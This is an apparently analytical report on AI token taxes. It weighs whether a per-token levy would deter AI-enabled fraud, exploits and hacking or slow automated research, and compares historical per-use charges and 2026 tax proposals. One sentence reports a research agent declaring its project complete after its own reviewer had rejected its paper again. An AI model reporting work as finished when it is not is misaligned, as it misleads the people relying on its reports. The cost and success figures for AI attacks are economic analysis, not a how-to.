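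Like a levy, better defences can make an attack unprofitable. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), this happens once the chance of blocking the attack exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is its cost and b is what a success brings in. For the targeted fraud, that threshold is 99.75%, so defences that raised the failure rate from 99% to that level would deter it as well as the $15 levy would.

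A levy may need to rise as models become more capable. If a better model doubled the chance of success in the targeted fraud, the levy needed to stop it would rise from $15 to $35. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. A levy can directly reduce the first two, but their models suggest that AI increases all four. They warn against basing decisions on their exact figures, because AI risk modelling is so new and their method has limitations.

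### What attacks cost in tokens

The best real example of a thin margin comes from an experiment on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS, ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts in a simulation. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total. For the break-even test, this means each run had a 0.07% chance of winning about $1,847, and so earned $1.30 on average. A levy of just over 6% would have erased the profit.

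That thin margin would soon widen. Nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could skip many of them. If the attacker ruled out half the contracts in advance without missing either of the two flaws, the levy would have to be about 113% to erase the profit. The median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit also fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

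Once an attacker has found a vulnerable contract, the tokens needed to exploit it cost very little. *EvoPoC* (2026) lists the amount taken and average token use for dozens of simulated attacks. One took $2.5 million using about 136,000 tokens, which would cost 14 cents at $1 per million tokens. Another used nearly as many tokens and took nothing. Even for an attack that took only $200, a levy would have had to exceed $1,000 per million tokens to make it unprofitable. These figures leave out the cost of finding the contract, which is the only part a levy of ordinary size could affect.

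Other kinds of hacking are cheap too. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on 39 challenges from hacking competitions. In its main comparison, most models cost $1 to $4 per challenge solved, so a 10% levy would add 10 to 40 cents.

They also worked out how often each model would have succeeded on a smaller budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86% of the challenges when it could spend up to $2.10 on each attempt and 76% when the limit was $0.80. For an attacker who can afford $2.10 per attempt, a levy of about 160% has the same effect as cutting the limit to $0.80, so it would lower the attacker's success rate by only about 10 percentage points.

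Refusals made a much bigger difference in the same tests. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the challenges in an early run and solved 9% of them. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87%, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

A longer attack costs more, though far less than one widely read estimate suggested. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) estimates that one attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network costs $12,500. This assumes that all 100 million tokens in the budget cost $125 per million, the price of output tokens from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. But most of an agent's tokens are input tokens, which are much cheaper.

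*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects the prices that AISI published later. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack, but Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026. Crosley guesses from Mythos Preview's list price that a run cost a few hundred dollars. If a run cost $425, a completed attack would cost about $700 on average at that success rate, and a 10% levy would add about $70.

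The payoff can be much larger. Xiao and colleagues mention a thief who took more than $120 million from the cryptocurrency trading application Balancer in November 2025. A one-in-10,000 chance of stealing that much is worth $12,000. But AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and the attacker starts from inside it, so a real attack would probably succeed less often and cost more.

### The rest of a criminal's expenses

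Token prices are much better documented than F, the other costs of a crime. Crosley describes one session that gives a partial idea of F. A researcher at Anthropic used an open-weight model to build a working attack on a flaw that already had a public fix. The tokens cost $20.40, and the job took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, that time would cost $20, so a 10% levy on tokens would raise the total cost by only about 5%. The increase would be a smaller percentage for actual criminals, who also have to move stolen money and avoid arrest.

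A levy can still be useful when costs of this kind are high. In the invented fraud, raising F from $20 to $94 would leave a profit of only $1, and a levy of $0.20 per million tokens would then be enough to stop it. So the important figure is the profit per token after all other costs. But a criminal using somebody else's account pays neither the token price nor the levy.

Some misusers aren't after money, such as a person making sexual images of someone they know. For them, V is the most they would pay, and it only has to exceed a bill that may be a few cents.

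### Is price the limit on automated AI research?

In automated research, the buyer expects useful results and often has a large budget. A levy would slow the work only if the cost of tokens were limiting it.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much improvement money buys in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in two years. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimates that people now need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave agents running six different models up to $10,000 each to cover tokens and experiments.

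GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedups that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The best agent was more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on the value of the contributors' time. The limit for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if 1% of progress costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

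The newer agents were still improving at $3,300, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same small gain well into the thousands of dollars. But computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a 10% levy on tokens would have added only 1% to 3% to the total.

Because spending on agents has diminishing returns, a levy can reduce token use without reducing research much. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, so the first dollars buy a lot and later ones buy little. Suppose that a 1% increase in a company's use of agents always raises the value of its results by 0.1%. If the company sets its budget to maximize profit, the results are worth ten times what it spends on agents. A 10% rise in price then cuts its use of agents by about 10% but the value of its results by only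 about 1%.

Agents may not spend all the money they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that both ended with less than half the token budget spent, so cheaper tokens would not have helped either agent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

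In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026), each new generation of models quickly makes the improvements within its reach, then slows down until the next one arrives. The latest results show how quickly that reach can grow. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts at planning AI experiments, while a separate agent did the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a given score with less than half the computing time the best expert needed, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Even if tokens made up that entire cost, a levy would have to reach about 2,900% to make the model as expensive as the experts. The tasks had quick feedback and clear scores, which may favour models.

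*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 also beat human-built systems on five of six AI-development tasks and roughly matched them on the sixth. The July limit of a few thousand dollars on the NanoGPT task may therefore be out of date.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which running agents with more computing reliably improved their performance. It also describes a method that produced new results in mathematics, biology and programming for a few hundred dollars per problem. A 10% levy would add a few tens of dollars per problem, which is unlikely to deter anyone who wants the result.

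The companies whose research matters most don't publish how much they spend on running models for that research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on inference as a share of research spending, but they quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

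In their model, if a company divides its budget efficiently, cutting one input by a small percentage reduces total research effort by that percentage times the input's share of the budget. Using 10% less inference would therefore reduce research effort by about 0.5% if inference makes up 5% of the budget, and by about 5% if it makes up 50%. A levy would have even this effect only if it covered the company's internal use.

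Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing. By their rough estimate, for that to happen, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive, and the actual figure is about 9%, though rising. In their model, the strength of this feedback depends partly on how much of research spending goes to inference. A levy that left that share unchanged would slow research somewhat without weakening the feedback.

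### Which uses would a levy discourage?

A modest levy should discourage uses that bring in barely more than their tokens cost. These include mass campaigns, speculative searches through thousands of targets, and careless runs by people who pay by the token. The levy would do little to stop a targeted attack on a valuable victim or slow a well-funded research programme.

Even among mass attacks, a levy would mostly stop the least profitable ones. If many criminals are searching for flaws, they will continue until another search would barely cover its cost, so even a small levy will always stop some searches. But most of the money comes from a few large thefts. Xiao and colleagues also found that two of the 19 contracts their agents exploited accounted for 92% of the simulated takings. A levy could therefore prevent many attempts but only a small part of the loss.

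### Defenders pay the levy too

Companies and volunteers also use AI to find flaws so they can fix them. Breunig argues that security has become a spending race, in which defenders must use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will. This suggests that a levy would hurt defenders, who may have to buy the most tokens.

But the result changes if attackers pay the levy as well. Suppose breaking into a system is worth $10,000 to a criminal. With tokens at $1 per million, the criminal can afford to search with 10 billion tokens, and the defender has to match that. A levy of $1 per million doubles the price, so the criminal can afford only 5 billion tokens, and the defender can match that for the same $10,000. Breunig similarly argues that falling token prices don't change the cost of defence, which depends on what a break-in is worth.

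A levy puts the defender at a disadvantage if the criminal buys from an untaxed host. The criminal can still afford 10 billion tokens, while a defender paying a 50% levy would need $15,000 to match them. A bank or hospital is much more likely than a criminal to buy from a taxed supplier.

Attackers may also need fewer tokens, because they can work from a published report of a flaw, while defenders must find unreported flaws. In *BountyBench* (2025), an agent using an older model wrote 2.4 million output tokens on 40 tasks when it had to find each flaw itself, and 0.84 million when it was given a report. If that ratio held generally, defenders would pay about three times as much as attackers under a per-token levy. But defenders can share the cost. Breunig notes that when companies pay to check a free software library, all its users benefit, although popular libraries also attract more attackers.

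At current prices, an ordinary levy would be a small part of most defenders' costs. Crosley reports that when AISI tested its own research platform, a model found a five-step route into a test copy for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so a 10% levy would have added less than £100. AISI still needed its most experienced engineers to judge which findings were important, and a levy on tokens would not raise the cost of their time.

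Some defensive work hardly benefits from extra tokens. Kassianik and colleagues had models investigate past break-ins using security records. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The scores probably overstate the models' skill, because the records are public and old, and some models could answer half the questions without looking at them. A levy is more likely to weaken defensive searches for unknown flaws, which are much more like the hacking challenges, where a larger budget did help.

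## What happened when other automated activity was charged per use

By the break-even test, a charge on each use should first stop activity that earns barely more than it costs. Some evidence of whether it does comes from email, stock markets and blockchains, where automated users can act thousands of times a day at almost no cost and people have proposed or imposed a charge on each action.

### Postage for email

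In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making each email take computing time to send. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. Solving it might take 10 seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Because the address is part of the puzzle, anyone sending the same text to a million people would have to solve a million puzzles.

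"Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" proposed making an email sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message instead of charging money, so that a note to a friend wouldn't cost as much as a postage stamp. People could accept mail from frequent correspondents without a puzzle, and approved bulk senders could pay a trusted agent who knew a shortcut to the answers.

Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They began with spammers who buy their own computers. Running a PC cost about $1 a day, and they assumed the spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from each machine. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, the highest price they found, each PC would need to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in that $2. Each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to keep a PC from reaching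 that rate.

But many spammers hijack other people's computers and pay nothing to run them. A puzzle can't make their spam unprofitable, though it limits how many emails each machine can send. If spammers controlled a million machines, as Laurie and Clayton assumed, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 emails a day to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, leaving out mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt. To see how many honest senders the puzzles would affect, they examined the outgoing email of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

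| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of average honest use | 8 (if spammers' machines are four times as fast) | 4 |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on their computers and send all their email at once, while a spammer's machines run all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. According to the website CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable. CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with a record of each computer's past behaviour. Most computers never send email directly, so when a new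 one starts, the chance that it is sending spam is above 95%.

### What one spam campaign earned

Laurie and Clayton had to rely on press reports for how often spam leads to a sale. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that received orders through intermediary machines. They ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in outgoing spam to point to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but collected no card details.

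In 26 days, the computers they were watching sent 347,590,389 pharmacy emails, which led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88. The revenue per million emails was therefore

$2,731.88 / 347.6 ≈ $7.86

A charge of $7.86 per million emails, less than a thousandth of a cent each, would have taken all the revenue from the spam. The spammer probably had to split that revenue about equally with the pharmacy programme, so even $3.93 per million would have ended the spammer's profit. At the higher rate, sending 60 legitimate emails a day from one computer would cost about 17 cents a year.

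If a computer cost $1 a day to run, solving a puzzle of about 0.7 seconds would have cost as much as the average Storm email earned. Laurie and Clayton thought a much larger charge was necessary because they allowed for spam earning over 120 times as much per email. But Storm's operators used hijacked machines, which they didn't pay for. Each machine could solve about 127,000 such puzzles a day, and Laurie and Clayton reported that exploited machines sent an average of only 21,000 emails a day.

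Charging money would have a similar weakness if the owner of the hijacked computer got the bill. At 21,000 emails a day, the bill would be about $5 a month, which might at least prompt some owners to look for the cause.

The business probably depended on free computers. Kanich and colleagues report that spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, about ten times what this campaign earned for the same number. They infer that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, and that their margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt them.

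The same charge might not have stopped Storm's more dangerous emails, which tricked people into installing the program that hijacked their computers. In one campaign of this kind, about one email in 265,000 led someone to run a harmless copy of the program. At $7.86 per million emails, each newly hijacked computer would have cost about $2. The operators might well have paid that, since they could also use the computers to attack websites.

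These figures come from very few sales, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam. The figures still suggest that a tiny charge could have ended the pharmacy campaign if the spammers themselves had had to pay it.

### Canada's fee on stock-market messages

On April 1, 2012, Canada's stock-market regulator began charging for every message that traders sent to an exchange, including new orders, changes and cancellations. Until then it had charged only for completed trades. The new fee was about 0.022 cents per message, with some exemptions for registered market makers. It applied on all Canadian exchanges, so traders could not avoid it by switching exchanges.

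Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading in 248 Canadian stocks in March and April 2012, adjusting for US market volatility. They classed 94 of the 3,516 trader identities in their data as message-intensive. These 94 produced about 82% of all messages. On average, each sent 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades.

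After the fee began, the heaviest automated users sent about 31% fewer messages, and their share of all messages fell from 84.4% to 79.5%. These figures imply that everyone else's messages fell by only about 4%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the heaviest users.

This was a large response to a small charge, since 250,000 messages cost only $55. Malinova and colleagues suggest that uncertainty contributed. The regulator divided its costs among traders according to their shares of messages and trades, so nobody knew the April rate in advance, and traders who stayed active while others cut back could have faced very high bills. The charge for a typical trade also rose from about 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents, which would have cost a trader making 5,000 trades a day another $165. A message fee alone, at a rate known in advance, might have had less effect. The study had no Canadian stocks exempt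 from the fee for comparison, so other changes that April could also have contributed.

Many of the heaviest users were probably acting as market makers. A market maker offers to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and has to revise both offers whenever news arrives. If each revision costs money, the market maker will revise less often and widen the gap between the prices as protection. This gap, the bid-ask spread, is a cost to people who want to trade immediately. The spread rose by 9% after the fee began. Large institutions paid wider spreads. Small investors did not pay significantly more, but they earned less on their trades.

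*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) found that the fee helped investors making very large trades. When a fund buys a large block of shares in stages, fast traders can detect this and start buying too, which pushes up the price the fund pays for the rest. Using data on about 1.2 million institutional trades, Korajczyk and Murphy estimated that after the fee began, fast traders' messages fell by about 20% and large trades moved the price about 15% less.

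But the fixed part of trading costs rose by about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $30 on a $100,000 trade. The two effects cancelled out for trades of about $2 million, so smaller institutional trades became more expensive and larger ones cheaper. They also report that a 2018 version of the study by Malinova and colleagues did find that spreads widened by 0.9 basis points for small investors. In a later article, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), Korajczyk and Murphy conclude that the fee made uninformed traders subsidise well-informed ones more than before.

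The fee clearly reduced automated messages, but whether it reduced harmful ones more than useful ones is much less clear. A uniform fee discourages the frequent revisions that let market makers offer small investors good prices, as well as those that let fast traders exploit large orders.

### Italy's tax on rapid order changes

Italy introduced a more selective tax in 2013. Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe* describes a charge of 0.02% on orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second. The tax applied only if a trader's changed and cancelled orders in a security exceeded 60% of their completed orders. On a €10,000 order, the tax would be €2, thousands of times the Canadian fee.

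Italy's tax on high-frequency trading was also easier to avoid. A trader could wait slightly longer than half a second before cancelling, or complete enough orders to stay below the 60% threshold. Market makers, pension funds and exchange-traded funds were exempt. The tax applied wherever the trade took place, but critics still expected trading to move elsewhere, according to IR Impact's *Italy targets high-frequency trading* (2013).

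It is hard to tell how many rapid changes the tax prevented, because Italy brought in a broader tax on share trading in the same year. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) compared how trading in taxed and untaxed assets changed when the broader taxes in Italy and France began. Investors traded early to avoid the tax, bought untaxed assets instead, and moved to other trading platforms and financial products. High-frequency trading on regulated exchanges responded by far the most. Together, these forms of avoidance explained up to 60% of the revenue shortfall.

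France also had a tax on cancelled orders. *The Impact of the French Financial Transaction Tax on HFT Activities* cites a government estimate that the tax raised nothing in 2012. Traders may have slowed their cancellations, or they may have continued as before under an exemption. Either would explain the lack of revenue, so it is weak evidence about whether the tax worked.

### Trading bots on cheap blockchains

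Blockchains show what can happen when automated activity becomes cheaper. Users pay a fee for each transaction based on the computing it needs, measured in units called gas. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are networks built on Ethereum, a major blockchain, to handle more transactions at lower cost.

Trading bots on these networks try to profit from price differences between exchanges. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* explains that pending transactions there are not public, which makes it harder to spot a particular opportunity. Bots therefore send large numbers of speculative transactions, each of which checks for a price gap and trades only if it finds one. If there is no gap, the bot loses only the fee.

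If one attempt in 1,000 finds a $2 profit, the average attempt brings in 0.2 cents. A fee of 1 cent per attempt would keep the bots away, but with a fee of 0.1 cents they would keep adding attempts until so many were competing for the same $2 that the average attempt earned no more than the fee.

Something like this seems to have happened on Base. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) reports that between November 2024 and February 2025, Base added about three times the capacity of Ethereum's main network, and spam bots used almost all of it. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit these bots compete for.) The bots' constant demand kept other users' fees up when the added capacity should have lowered them.

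*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) estimates that arbitrage bots, most of them speculative, used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only about 7% on Arbitrum. It attributes the differences to factors such as how each network orders transactions and how often it adds new ones, so the fee isn't the only influence on bot activity. Category Labs estimates that spam used about a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025.

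Bots used about 57% of Optimism's gas but paid less than a tenth of its fees, according to The Defiant's *Fighting MEV Spam Bots Is Vital to Scaling Blockchains*. They therefore paid at most about a twelfth as much per unit of gas as other users.

A higher minimum fee would probably reduce failed trading attempts most. These attempts are wasteful because they only take up capacity, whereas a successful trade narrows a price gap and so helps other users get a consistent price. Bots could not easily avoid the fee, because they have to trade on the network where the price gap is. Flashbots prefers to have bots bid openly for trading opportunities, which would reduce their need to search at random. It has an interest in this solution because it is promoting its own auction design.

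Low fees can also help criminals. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* (2026) argues that near-zero fees on Ethereum itself would allow address poisoning on an industrial scale. In this scam, the attacker sends a trivial payment from an address that resembles one the victim uses, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong one. This is a prediction, but the logic is the same as for Storm's pharmacy emails, since each attempt is worth almost nothing and so the attacker has to make millions of them.

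### Where AI inference differs

In all three cases, a per-use charge worked best against people who acted many thousands of times, gained very little each time, and had no way to continue without paying. Some risky AI use fits this description, but a levy on tokens faces difficulties that these charges did not.

Tokens are only one input to the harmful act. Dwork and Naor's puzzle had to be solved for every recipient, whereas a spammer can pay a model to write one email and then send it to a million people. A levy matters more if the model writes each email individually. At 300 tokens per email and $1 per million tokens, a million emails would cost $300 to write, about 38 times what Storm earned from sending that many. Spammers like Storm's would not use a model this way at that price, even without a levy. Those who do must expect to earn far more per email, so they can afford a higher levy.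 The hypothetical mass campaign in the previous section earned about 300 times as much per message as Storm.

A fixed levy could still keep spammers from personalising the cheapest kind of spam as token prices fall. If tokens cost 1 cent per million, writing a million emails would cost $3, which Storm could have afforded. A levy of $0.50 per million tokens would add $150 to that.

Charging for AI use is also difficult because honest users are often heavy users. An exploited computer sent about 350 times as many emails as the average honest one, so a charge per email could in principle ruin spammers while barely affecting everyone else. But the engineer whose Claude Code use Vartziotis and colleagues recorded consumed about 100 million tokens a week, as many as AISI allowed for one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network. A per-token levy would charge the same for the engineer's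 week as for an attack attempt that used the full allowance.

AI users also have more ways to avoid a charge than the bots and the Canadian traders did. They can buy from another host or run a downloaded model. A criminal can also use a stolen account and leave the owner with the bill, much as Storm's operators did with hijacked computers.

Speculative searches for software flaws are the closest match to the trading bots. One example is the smart-contract scan by Xiao and colleagues, which barely paid for itself. A levy could discourage many such searches, but it may also reduce useful automated work, as happened under the Canadian fee. A volunteer who looks for the same flaws to fix them earns nothing from finding one, and may give up at a lower levy than a thief would.

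## The token taxes proposed so far

Most of the token taxes under discussion in 2026 would add 2% to 10% to the price of AI. Nearly all their supporters want the revenue, to create jobs for people whom AI puts out of work or to replace the wage taxes those people would have paid. Slesinsky's original aim of making automated loops more expensive has almost disappeared from the debate.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

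The most detailed proposal is H.R. 10044, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on August 6, 2026, with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs as original sponsors. The House sent the bill to its education and tax committees.

PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes how the tax would work. Each year, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would do two calculations and pay the larger amount:

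tax = the larger of 0.02 × V and 0.03 × R

V is the fair market value of the tokens a developer's models process. R is what the developer receives for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies. Including those dealings should stop the developer from avoiding the tax by selling tokens cheaply to a subsidiary.

Casar uses two calculations because AI companies might try "rapidly changing the definition of a token", according to an interview in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. But if a company sells all its tokens at the market price, V equals R and the 3% calculation gives the larger amount. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when V is more than 1.5 times R, which could happen if a company gives away many tokens or sells generous flat-rate plans.

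The project in *Beyond the Library* paid about $1,200 in subscriptions for tokens worth $13,681 at metered rates. If all of a provider's customers were like this, it would owe $274 for each, or 23% of its revenue, instead of $36. The bill could therefore cost subscription companies much more than its low rates suggest, unless the Treasury Department decides that tokens in a subscription are worth only what subscribers pay.

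The token calculation could also cover a developer's use of its own models, which a tax on sales would miss. PRIA's summary refers to the tokens a company processes, which would seem to include those it uses for research. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the tokens companies sell, which would leave out internal use. Even if internal use counts, a developer would owe nothing extra for it until V passed 1.5 times R, and the bill excludes some research.

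Above that point, a 2% levy would apply to internal use. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer would use about 1% less inference. If inference made up half its research budget, research effort would fall by about 0.5% in the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

Casar's office says the company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A hospital that replaced its billing clerks with a downloaded model would owe the tax, but a fraudster running the same model would not, because he has no staff to replace.

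The rates of 2% and 3% apply while a measure of unemployment called U-4 is at or below 5%, and they increase when U-4 goes above 5%. U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax could therefore rise in a recession that AI didn't cause, but it would not change after a wave of accidents involving unattended agents.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as childcare and building houses.

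### Proposals from business and politics

The investor Mark Cuban proposed a fixed levy in May 2026. According to Digital Today, commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens. Open-source models and models that people run on their own devices would be exempt.

Cuban mainly wants to save energy, which makes this the only new proposal aimed chiefly at changing how companies use AI. He expects the levy to encourage better tokenisation (the way a model divides up text), more caching, smarter routing of requests, and better use of regional computing. But a levy on the number of tokens would mostly reward the first, while a tax on electricity would reward all four. Caching a long history or sending an easy question to a smaller model saves computing without reducing the token count.

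Cuban also expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which could reduce the federal debt or help workers. At the full 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require about 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year, roughly seven times the volume Sacra estimates for OpenRouter.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10% surcharge on token charges and says DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay it. The government would hold the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which workers will need help or when.

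Weinberg chose 10% to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes, which would reduce the incentive to replace people with AI. The effect is small when AI is much cheaper than a worker. If $5,000 worth of tokens replaces an employee on $60,000, the employer pays $500 in token tax instead of $6,000 in payroll tax, and the government collects $5,500 less.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank, disputes that the tax code favours automation. It points out that firms can deduct the full cost of wages but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. That comparison doesn't apply well to tokens, because a company that buys them as a service can normally deduct the cost straight away and owes no payroll tax on them.

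Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Amodei called this a "reasonable solution to the problem" while admitting it was against his economic interest. Bill Gates has also called for a tax on tokens and robots, arguing that the current system encourages companies to replace people with machines.

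The hardest proposal to assess came from Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Steyer wanted to charge large AI companies a fraction of a cent for every unit of data they process, without specifying the fraction. If the unit is a token, a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, over 12 times the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra, while a hundred-thousandth of a cent would come to 10 cents per million. Steyer planned to tax large-scale corporate use but not consumers, and to put the money in a public investment fund.

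### Taxing consumers but not businesses

Economists who support a token tax tend to want the opposite of Steyer's plan. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would charge consumers, for example per thousand words, and exempt businesses. In Lockwood's view, as described in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, someone would pay the tax for using ChatGPT to write a love letter but not for using it to plan an advertising campaign.

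About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so Korinek and Lockwood want to prepare for a time when wages make up a smaller share of national income. They would shift taxation towards consumption, partly through a token tax on consumers. They don't propose a rate. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

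The exemption would cover much of the use that worries people most. Korinek and Lockwood say the tax should not apply to AI systems used in research, so a company automating its AI research would pay nothing. A firm that left a thousand agents running overnight would also pay nothing. The tax would apply to someone running a careless agent at home and to a criminal with an ordinary consumer account.

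### How a government might collect the tax

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to collect a token tax. It proposes charging a percentage of the customer's bill, with exemptions for business customers and small AI companies. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, even if the data centre is elsewhere, so countries without their own AI companies could also benefit.

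Irwin and colleagues worry that developers would under-report their tokens to the government. A developer might count the same text in a way that gives a lower number, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or leave out the tokens its model uses for reasoning. They would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for checking the count. It would proceed in three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed:

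1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported token count with its own usage logs. This is a black-box audit, because the auditor can see the model's outputs but not how it produces them.
2. The cloud company identifies which model the developer ran and charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses per run, with different averages for different languages. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date. The idea comes from Norway, which has used standard values to tax oil companies that might otherwise understate theirs.
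3. The developer gives outside auditors enough information about how the model generates text to confirm the count. This is a white-box audit, and Irwin and colleagues treat it as a last resort because it could expose trade secrets.

Once one of these stages has produced a figure, the cloud company reports to the government how much tax is due. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so a government that started now would have to rely on the third.

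In the second stage, the tax would also no longer discourage long runs more than short ones. If the developer owes tax on an average run, a run ten times as long as average incurs the same tax as a short one. This is close to Slesinsky's tax on each API call and has the same weakness.

Some developers also own the computers their models run on, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a company, but it would then be checking its own figures.

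Much of this procedure seems unnecessary for a percentage levy, because the tax depends on the size of the bill, and governments already know how to audit sales. An accurate count matters more for a fixed levy like Cuban's, or for tokens that nobody buys. It could also help when a company sells AI and other software together for a single price.

Collecting token counts could also create problems. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected to Cuban's plan partly because the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who failed to report it. Irwin and colleagues say that cloud companies should preserve privacy when they collect the data, but they leave the method to future research.

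### Why a token is a poor unit to tax

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Each developer can make its own list, so one developer's tokenizer might treat "unattended" as a single token while another's cuts it into "un", "attend" and "ed". Under a fixed levy per token, the second developer would owe three times as much tax for the same word.

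A developer can reduce what it owes under a fixed levy per token by adding longer pieces of text to its tokenizer's vocabulary. Suppose a customer's documents come to 1.2 million tokens and the levy is $0.50 per million. If a new tokenizer fits 20% more text into each token, the same documents come to 1 million tokens, and the levy falls from $0.60 to $0.50. The developer can raise its price per token by 20% and earn as much as before.

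Irwin and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because better tokenizers also save energy. They take differences between languages more seriously. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same message, its speakers would pay twice as much under the fixed levy.

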